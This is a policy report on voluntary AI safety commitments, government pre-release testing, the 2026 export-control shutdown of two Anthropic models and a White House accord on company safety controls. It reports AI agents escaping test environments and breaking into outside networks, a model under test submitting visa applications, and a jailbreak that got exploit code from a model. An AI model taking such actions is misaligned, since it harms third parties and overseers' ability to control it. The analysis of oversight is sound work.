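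Google had labelled the model "experimental". According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google published a short report called a model card on April 16, when it released a nearly identical "preview" version. The card did not mention outside testing. On April 28, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them, and its later technical reports did not name them either.

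In August, PauseAI published a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and, as Fortune reported, "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They argued that labelling a model experimental makes no difference, because a model has been deployed once anyone on the internet can use it (PauseAI, 2025). They also asked Google to commit to a timetable for future safety reports.

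A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.) But Google also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March 25 release.

The wording of the commitments partly supports each side. Neither text set a deadline for publishing a report, so Google could argue that a card published three weeks late still counted. The Seoul text also did not require companies to give the British government access before a release. PauseAI accused Google only of violating "the spirit" of the promise to assess risks.

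The complaint about secrecy is stronger. In Seoul, companies promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models, "if at all". According to the letter, Google refused to tell journalists whether the UK institute had taken part. It did not confirm the institute's involvement until August, five months after the release. Calling the release experimental is also a weak defence. The 2023 promise applied to significant public releases of models stronger than those already available, and Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet and the leader on common benchmarks.

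The text could easily have prevented the dispute by requiring a report on the day of release and defining what counts as a report. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether Google had broken its commitment, and the parliamentarians could do little more than complain in public.

### What happened to the 2023 commitments after Biden

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he took office in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the companies' commitments. The commitments should still apply by their own terms, because Congress has not passed a law covering substantially the same issues. A company could argue that state or European rules now cover those issues, since the text does not specify whose regulations count.

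The Biden White House, which had asked for the commitments, promised to remind companies of their responsibilities but never set up a way to monitor them. When Biden left office in January 2025, the new administration therefore had no programme to continue or close. After that, any pressure to comply came mostly from journalists, researchers and campaigners.

One of the first public disputes came in March 2025, when the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. By August, Anthropic (2025) was again listing the 2023 commitments, among eight sets of voluntary commitments. But it linked the safety practices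 it described to other agreements, mainly the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct.

### Companies that weakened their promises to stop

The promise to stop work on a dangerous model has proved harder to keep than the promises to test and report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. In December 2025, all four had been among the six companies whose frameworks covered halting both release and development.

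Anthropic attracted the most attention when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause training until its safeguards were fully in place. According to Coinlive, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that a commitment to halt unilaterally was meaningless if competitors kept going. On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes the revision more blandly, as reflecting its "current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk".

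OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Kaplan's argument is partly convincing. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses, and the public may gain little if a competitor builds an equally dangerous model a few months later. In the model by Han and colleagues, a commitment to safety takes effect only when both developers make it, for much the same reason. But the companies knew they had competitors when they signed in Seoul, and they promised to stop without making an exception for what others do. They were free to revise their frameworks if they explained why, and Anthropic did explain. It is much less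 clear whether a framework without a firm promise to stop still meets the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic has also added promises about disclosure, and it now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. These reports are subject to review by independent outsiders. They give the public more evidence about the company's decisions than it had in 2023, but Anthropic still makes those decisions itself.

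## What do the pre-release testing agreements require, and can a company refuse?

The agreements call for AI developers to give government evaluators access to major new models, usually before release, but a company can legally refuse. Nothing the US government has published about the agreements lets officials stop a release. But in June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI limited the first release of its next model at the government's request. A company thinking of refusing a test now has to consider government powers, such as export controls, that the agreements don't mention.

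### The American testing agreements

Under its August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce the models' risks. MeriTalk reported that CAISI planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

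CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements. NIST attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not say what changed.

CAISI's agreements of May 5, 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use secret information about weapons or government networks without showing it to the company. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

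Developers often reduce or remove safeguards for these tests because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out. Someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards could use that capability. Removing the refusals lets evaluators measure how dangerous the model could be. These tests don't show how well the public version is protected, so evaluators have to test its safeguards separately.

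CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, so companies do share some models with it before release. But NIST did not list the evaluations or say how long they took, how many models they covered, or how often a developer changed something as a result.

NIST's public descriptions of the agreements are press releases, which mention no minimum testing time or power to delay a model's release. They describe the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer to decide what to do about a bad result. Companies sometimes act quickly. In 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

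### Britain's access

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, and its access varies. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with it only after release. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the institute joined the US government and private testers in looking for weaknesses in Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

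The British government has also signed broader memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). It published all three, so outsiders know more about their wording than about the wording of the American agreements. The memoranda are not legally binding and deal largely with matters such as using AI in public services. They provide for cooperation with the institute but do not entitle it to test every new model or to hold one back.

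### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The American agreements cover a broad range of national security risks. Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a separate process that focuses on cyberattacks and gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

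The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model's cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The method for measuring those capabilities is classified. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a company may not know in advance where the threshold is.

The other was a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

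- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The trusted partners' early access comes after the 30 days, so the delay before a public release can be longer than that. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a May draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had wanted 14.

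The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal publication, pointed out that the order invokes no statute that could have supported one.

The clause gives companies only limited protection. It limits only the section on frontier models, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not win a case just by showing that officials had ignored the clause.

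The new process also made testing less visible. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo.

### Export controls take two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, a week after the order. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

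At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

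The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is the company's account, and the government has not published comparable evidence for its side.

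Anthropic then worked with the government on a fix. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

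This joint evaluation clearly accompanied a change to a widely used model, but it is weaker evidence that voluntary testing works, because Anthropic made the change while the government was keeping the company's newest products off the market. It is also unclear why the models had to stay offline for so long if CAISI did consider even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. The same day, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

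1. Give designated officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards for those models.
2. Notify officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and share the fixes for independent testing.
3. Provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.
4. Help develop a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

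Anthropic presented these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not describe them as conditions for getting its models back. But it announced them at the end of an 18-day shutdown that the government could have prolonged, so it is hard to know how freely the company chose them.

### Did the government have the power to do this?

The Commerce Department relied on a confidential notice, a document used to inform one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". One of the rules the department cited covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country.

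A larger problem is that using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself. Someone using Fable sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

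The essay argues that access to a model should not count as an export merely because it makes distillation possible. In distillation, a competitor collects a large number of a model's answers and uses them to train its own. The department could point to this risk, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the essay compares model access to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

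Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which made an early ruling on the question less likely. Export-control law also exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules requiring agencies to consult the public and letting courts review their reasoning. Companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the law allows, but a model could be offline for weeks in the meantime.

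### OpenAI accepts a request

On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. No published order required this limit, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government requested it and that the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. OpenAI also told officials which partners were taking part.

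TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes a report that the administration would approve customers case by case. That would be much more like a licence than a test. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

OpenAI publicly disagreed, arguing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It also called the limited preview the surest path to a broader release within weeks. OpenAI had its own safety reasons for a gradual release, since it was unsure how people might combine the model with other tools. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open access that day, so the government's request evidently changed the timing.

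OpenAI could probably have refused without breaking any law, because the public record contains no order requiring it to wait. But it had just seen the government take a competitor's products offline within hours, and it may have preferred a 12-day delay to the risk of the same happening to its own products.

### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the June interventions in a letter asking the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority and technical evaluation. Rep. Sam Liccardo's office announced the letter in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

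Five senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to complain that nobody could predict what would trigger a restriction. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that this uncertainty could lead customers to switch from American models to Chinese ones. The senators did not oppose government intervention as such. They noted that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into another company's network, and they argued that the government "cannot be passive" about such abilities.

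The senators asked for answers within 30 days, including how a company could see and challenge the evidence against it. They also asked what legal authority the administration relied on when it informally asked a developer to modify a model, particularly if it raised the prospect of export controls, and how it recorded such requests. Without a record, a court or a later Congress would find it hard to tell whether a company had agreed freely or under pressure.

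### The unpublished framework

On the day the senators sent their letter, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House still declined to publish the framework, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The companies that attended a White House meeting on August 4 agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

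This gives the largest developers an advantage over smaller ones, which cannot prepare for rules they haven't read. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, several people briefed on the framework said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It did not clearly define "state of the art". Leaving out open-weight models creates an obvious gap, because testing before release matters more for them. If officials find a problem in a closed model after its release, the developer can change it or switch it off, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.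 However, open-weight models were behind the best closed ones, which may explain why the administration gave them less priority.

There is little evidence about how the framework has worked. In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) cited sources who said basic questions remained open, such as how a developer should contact the government and who would review its models. The framework also had no standard for reporting incidents publicly. A White House official said work with industry to implement the framework was continuing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the text was still unpublished.

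The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested government records on the framework and sued to get them. It obtained 132 pages, but these revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK institute's access.

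None of this reporting shows how many models have gone through the framework, how long the reviews took, or whether any company declined one, so it is too early to judge whether the process is better than June's improvised decisions.

CAISI's own position may also be changing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reported that staff at the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story raised concerns about the center's independence. Testers who answer to political staff may find it harder to report an unwelcome result, and companies may worry more about how officials will use what they hand over.

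### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A separate dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is clearer evidence of the consequences a company can face for refusing the government. That dispute was about how the military could use a product it was buying, not about a safety test.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the U.S. Department of Defense in July 2025. In later negotiations, it wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the defense secretary publicly directed the department to designate Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" on February 27, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United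 States Department of War*.

A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else. The designation went further by also restricting defense contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified military systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

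The department made its two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations illegal. The judge ruled that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the department had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

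Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology, commanders can't be sure the technology will be available when they need it. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to restrict contractors' use of Claude, unless that use creates the same uncertainty for the military.

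Anthropic defeated one designation in court but remained subject to the other, so winning in court may not be enough to protect a company considering a voluntary agreement.

### When does pressure become coercion?

The leading recent case on government pressure is *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's former financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the association, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that the state would be less interested in pursuing their other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups.

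The court held that these claims, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Officials can criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it. They can't threaten companies with legal penalties in order to punish or suppress views they dislike. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider:

- the official's choice of words and tone
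- whether the official has regulatory power over the company
- whether the company understood the message as a threat
- whether the message referred to harmful consequences for refusing.

The insurers had broken New York law, so Vullo could lawfully penalise them. But using that power to suppress speech could still be unconstitutional coercion, so the insurers' violations did not settle the case in Vullo's favour.

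Some of these factors fit the GPT-5.6 request. The government claimed power over OpenAI's product and had just used that power against a competitor. But the wording of the request is not public, and OpenAI did not say that anyone had threatened it. The government's stated concern was also national security, not OpenAI's opinions. *Vullo* would therefore probably not help OpenAI unless a court decided that releasing a model is itself protected speech, which remains unsettled. If releasing a model is protected speech, a compulsory approval system would need safeguards such as clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court.

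Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is closer to *Vullo*, since the judge in San Francisco found that the department had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. But a company that wins on this principle may still get little compensation. After *Vullo* returned to a lower court, the judges held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

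If a case doesn't involve speech, much depends on whether the government had the power it threatened to use. The Trump administration made a version of the argument that the government lacked that power against California's truck agreement. A developer could argue the same about a promise it made to avoid export controls, if courts decided that using a model online is not an export. But if a company accepts an informal request, a court has no order to review, and suing may damage the company's relationship with officials who will assess its next model.

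### Does a threat make an agreement illegitimate?

Critics on the right and left have described the new system as licensing under another name. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order had really created an involuntary approval system and that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this. The liberal Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion after the administration completed the framework.

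The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to letting a president decide in secret what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. A president could, for example, give one political party's national committee early access before an election and exclude the other, or hold back a model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. The article doesn't claim that either has happened, but because the rules are secret, outsiders might not find out if they did.

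The Fable case is weaker evidence for the article's claim that the administration was punishing companies for not complying. Anthropic had not refused to take part. By its own account, it had worked with the government for weeks on the approach behind the order, and officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The framework did not exist until August. The June shutdown shows that the government can withdraw a model, but not that it did so because the developer had refused a test.

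A defender of the administration could reply that a voluntary agreement works only if a credible threat backs it, as the legislative-threat model and the poor results of Responsible Care suggest. If OpenAI accepted a short delay because it feared a longer one, the threat may have produced restraint without a law.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because the threat in June differed from the one in the model. A law has to be debated in a legislature and usually applies to the whole industry, and companies can read it before they have to obey it. The export-control letter took effect immediately and named one developer. Officials could carry out the threat without a legislature, which made it more credible than a bill that might never pass, and easier to abuse.

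For a threat to work, companies also have to know how to avoid it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the shutdown as arbitrary because it did not follow from a formal test or an agreed threshold. Anthropic had cooperated with testing, but its products were still shut down three days after launch. If cooperation offers so little protection, companies have less reason to cooperate. They may also hesitate to report weaknesses in each other's models if a report can lead to an immediate shutdown.

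Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to stop a release, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The five senators also called for a statutory framework. Such a law could make the threat behind voluntary testing more legitimate without making every test compulsory. A developer would know which risks could lead to a restriction and could challenge a mistake.

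None of the 2026 disputes began with a company refusing to let CAISI test a model. No federal law requires developers to allow such testing, but a developer that refused would have to guess whether the government would drop the matter, complain publicly or look for another power to use.

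## What does the September 2026 White House accord commit companies to?

The accord commits six companies to four layers of checks on their most capable models: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. It mainly covers how companies examine themselves, unlike CAISI's testing agreements, which let government officials examine a model. The accord does not define an independent auditor or require a company to hold back a model after an unfavorable audit. The original text had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies agreed to dates for the first steps, including hiring an auditor by the end of the year.

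### The incidents behind the accord

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into systems unrelated to their tests. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and got into another company's network. Meta had disclosed its own incident by early August. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

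Basu called this the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet and described the accord as Washington's response. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An AI bill stalled in the Senate the same day.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord, despite its title, is not limited to future systems far more capable than people.

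### Who signed and who did not

| Company | Who signed | Had it made the 2023 commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Yes |
| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Yes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Yes |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | Yes |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, president | Yes |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | No |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a keynote speech at a company conference that day.

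Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and it is unclear why. Both made the 2023 voluntary commitments and published safety frameworks, and Microsoft signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026. They may have thought the accord was meant for companies with more advanced models of their own, but that would not explain why Nvidia signed, since it makes most of its money from chips. No foreign developer signed either. Companies outside the accord can release a model without paying for an audit, and they still benefit if the accord increases public trust in AI.

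### How the four layers fit together

The design resembles how public companies check their accounts. Staff keep the books, internal auditors review their work, an outside firm examines a sample, and a committee of directors reads the results.

Suppose an AI company wants to test whether a new model can find security flaws. Engineers cut the test computers off from the internet so that the model can't attack real systems, and they set an alarm for any attempt to connect. A separate team checks these internal controls by confirming that the connection is off and that somebody responds to the alarm. An outside auditor repeats some of those checks and looks for weaknesses the team missed. The board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

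All four Anthropic cases began when a model got online from an evaluation environment. Working versions of the first two layers might have been enough to prevent them.

### Internal controls

Under the first commitment, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developer intends. The monitoring covers both training and deployment, and includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

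Each company decides for itself at what level of capability a risk becomes unacceptable, because the accord does not set one. The word "unintended" is also hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps. If a customer asks an agent to repair a website, and the agent finds a password and uses it to log in to a supplier's server, the developer didn't plan that step, but it did build a model that looks for ways around obstacles. One company might record the login as a failure of its controls, while another might blame the customer's instructions.

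Much of this commitment repeats earlier promises, as all six signatories had published safety frameworks by December 2025. The concern with models that hack without being asked is newer. Earlier commitments dealt mostly with people misusing a model, so companies tested how much help it could give an attacker. The attention to training also matters, because this summer's incidents happened during testing and controls that began at release would have missed them.

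The accord is less demanding in one respect than the Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to stop work on a model they could not make safe enough. The accord calls for companies to fix the problems they find, but not to stop training or delay a release in the meantime.

### An internal team

The second commitment is to have a team check that the controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems. The accord does not specify how large the team should be, whether its members can have built the controls themselves, or what happens if an executive disagrees with the team.

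Every signatory already employed people to work on safety, but it is much less clear how much influence they had. Wang and colleagues had found little public evidence that such staff had influence at the companies that made the 2023 commitments. Judging by the New York Times report about OpenAI, the company's staff had noticed a danger and executives had overruled or ignored them. A new team could end up in the same position if it has no power to insist on a fix.

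### An outside auditor

The third commitment is to have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether the controls are working. This goes further than the outside testing most signatories already used. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models, for instance by trying to get around their safeguards. Auditing a company's controls means examining the company as well, which matters because a model could pass every test even if nobody at the company had been reading the alarms. An auditor might ask for the log of every alarm in the past six months, pick 20, and find out who responded and how long it took.

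The accord allows an auditor *or* an evaluator, so a company could argue that a round of model testing is enough. It also does not specify how much an auditor may see, how often audits take place or whether anyone outside the company reads the results.

Anthropic probably had the least to change, because its regular risk reports were already subject to outside review.

### A board committee

The fourth commitment is to have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify. People who find a problem can then reach the directors without going through executives who may be eager to release a model. This channel could have helped OpenAI's staff if their warnings had reached directors willing to act on them.

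On paper, OpenAI already had a stronger committee than the accord calls for. Its 2025 deal with Delaware preserves a safety committee that can halt a release, a power the accord does not give its committees. As listed companies, Google, Meta and Nvidia must already have audit committees of independent directors, so they could meet the commitment by adding AI to an existing committee's agenda. But directors chosen for their knowledge of accounting may struggle to judge a report on whether a model hides its abilities during tests.

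Independence is also harder to secure when one person controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. A director who passes the usual test of independence by having no business ties to the company can still depend on him to keep the seat.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", conceding that it is not legally binding in any obvious way. It created no new regulatory requirements. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes him as also calling it "almost like a constitution in a way" and "a form of protection". Unlike a constitution, which normally sets out who can overrule whom, the accord gives nobody outside a company the power to overrule that company.

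*Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026) summarizes a Newsweek commentary that attacked the phrase "morally binding," arguing that AI cannot conceive of morality and that people hardly associate the word with corporate boardrooms. The first objection is misplaced, because the promise binds companies and not their models. The second is more serious. A moral obligation works best when the people who made it would be ashamed to break it and others would notice if they did. Six chief executives and presidents publicly put their names to this one, which makes it harder for them to refuse openly, but because the promise is vague, they could easily keep it poorly without openly breaking it.

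The accord refers to eventually codifying its measures, but companies commit to them regardless. In 2023, by contrast, companies intended to keep their commitments only until similar regulation came into force. Under the newer wording, a signatory can't use the absence of a law as an excuse for doing nothing. The accord doesn't commit the White House to proposing a law, and officials showed little interest in doing so. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

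### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced an AI task force on October 4, five days after the signing. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees public companies' financial reporting and audits, so he should find the accord's structure familiar. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal government's personnel office in 2025.

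Congress did not create the Force, and no statute gives it powers of its own, so it cannot fine a company or order an audit. But its leaders run or help run agencies with considerable powers, and AI companies had seen in June how quickly the administration could take a product offline.

The Force acted before it had adopted a charter. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that its first "action" was prompted by an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. That week, the Force's leaders warned all AI companies against notifying the government late or doing too little to correct a problem, adding that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. None of the accord's four layers includes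 a duty to report incidents to the government, so within two weeks of the signing officials were asking for more than the companies had promised.

The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The charter started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which ends around February 12, 2027. Stan describes three pieces of work:

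- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord.
- Michael will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.
- The president's science advisers will write a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

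According to a White House account that Bloomberg cited, officials did not talk about new legislation or regulation that day.

The reporting system could matter more than the audits, because officials would learn about failures as they happen. But companies may be wary of using it. Michael, for example, works for the Defense Department, which has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic. A company in that position has reason to worry about how officials will use a candid report and, given the warning about delay, about staying silent. The Force could reduce the first worry by promising not to use a prompt report against the company that made it, a protection that other industries have found useful. Airline pilots in the United States can report many of their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and regulators generally agree not to use those reports to punish them.

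### The December deadlines

The companies and the Force agreed on dates for the accord's commitments at a meeting on December 3. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor, which broke the story and described the accord as "nonbinding". The White House published the commitments on X that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

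| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

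These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no comparable dates. In January, anyone will be able to ask a signatory whether it has hired an auditor, and the answer should be yes or no.

Some commitments became looser, though. The accord committed companies to having a team that checks whether their controls work, while the December version commits them to a team "to monitor model safety", which most of these companies could say they already had. The board committee only has to "aim" to meet. Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet its commitment by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, before anyone had examined anything.

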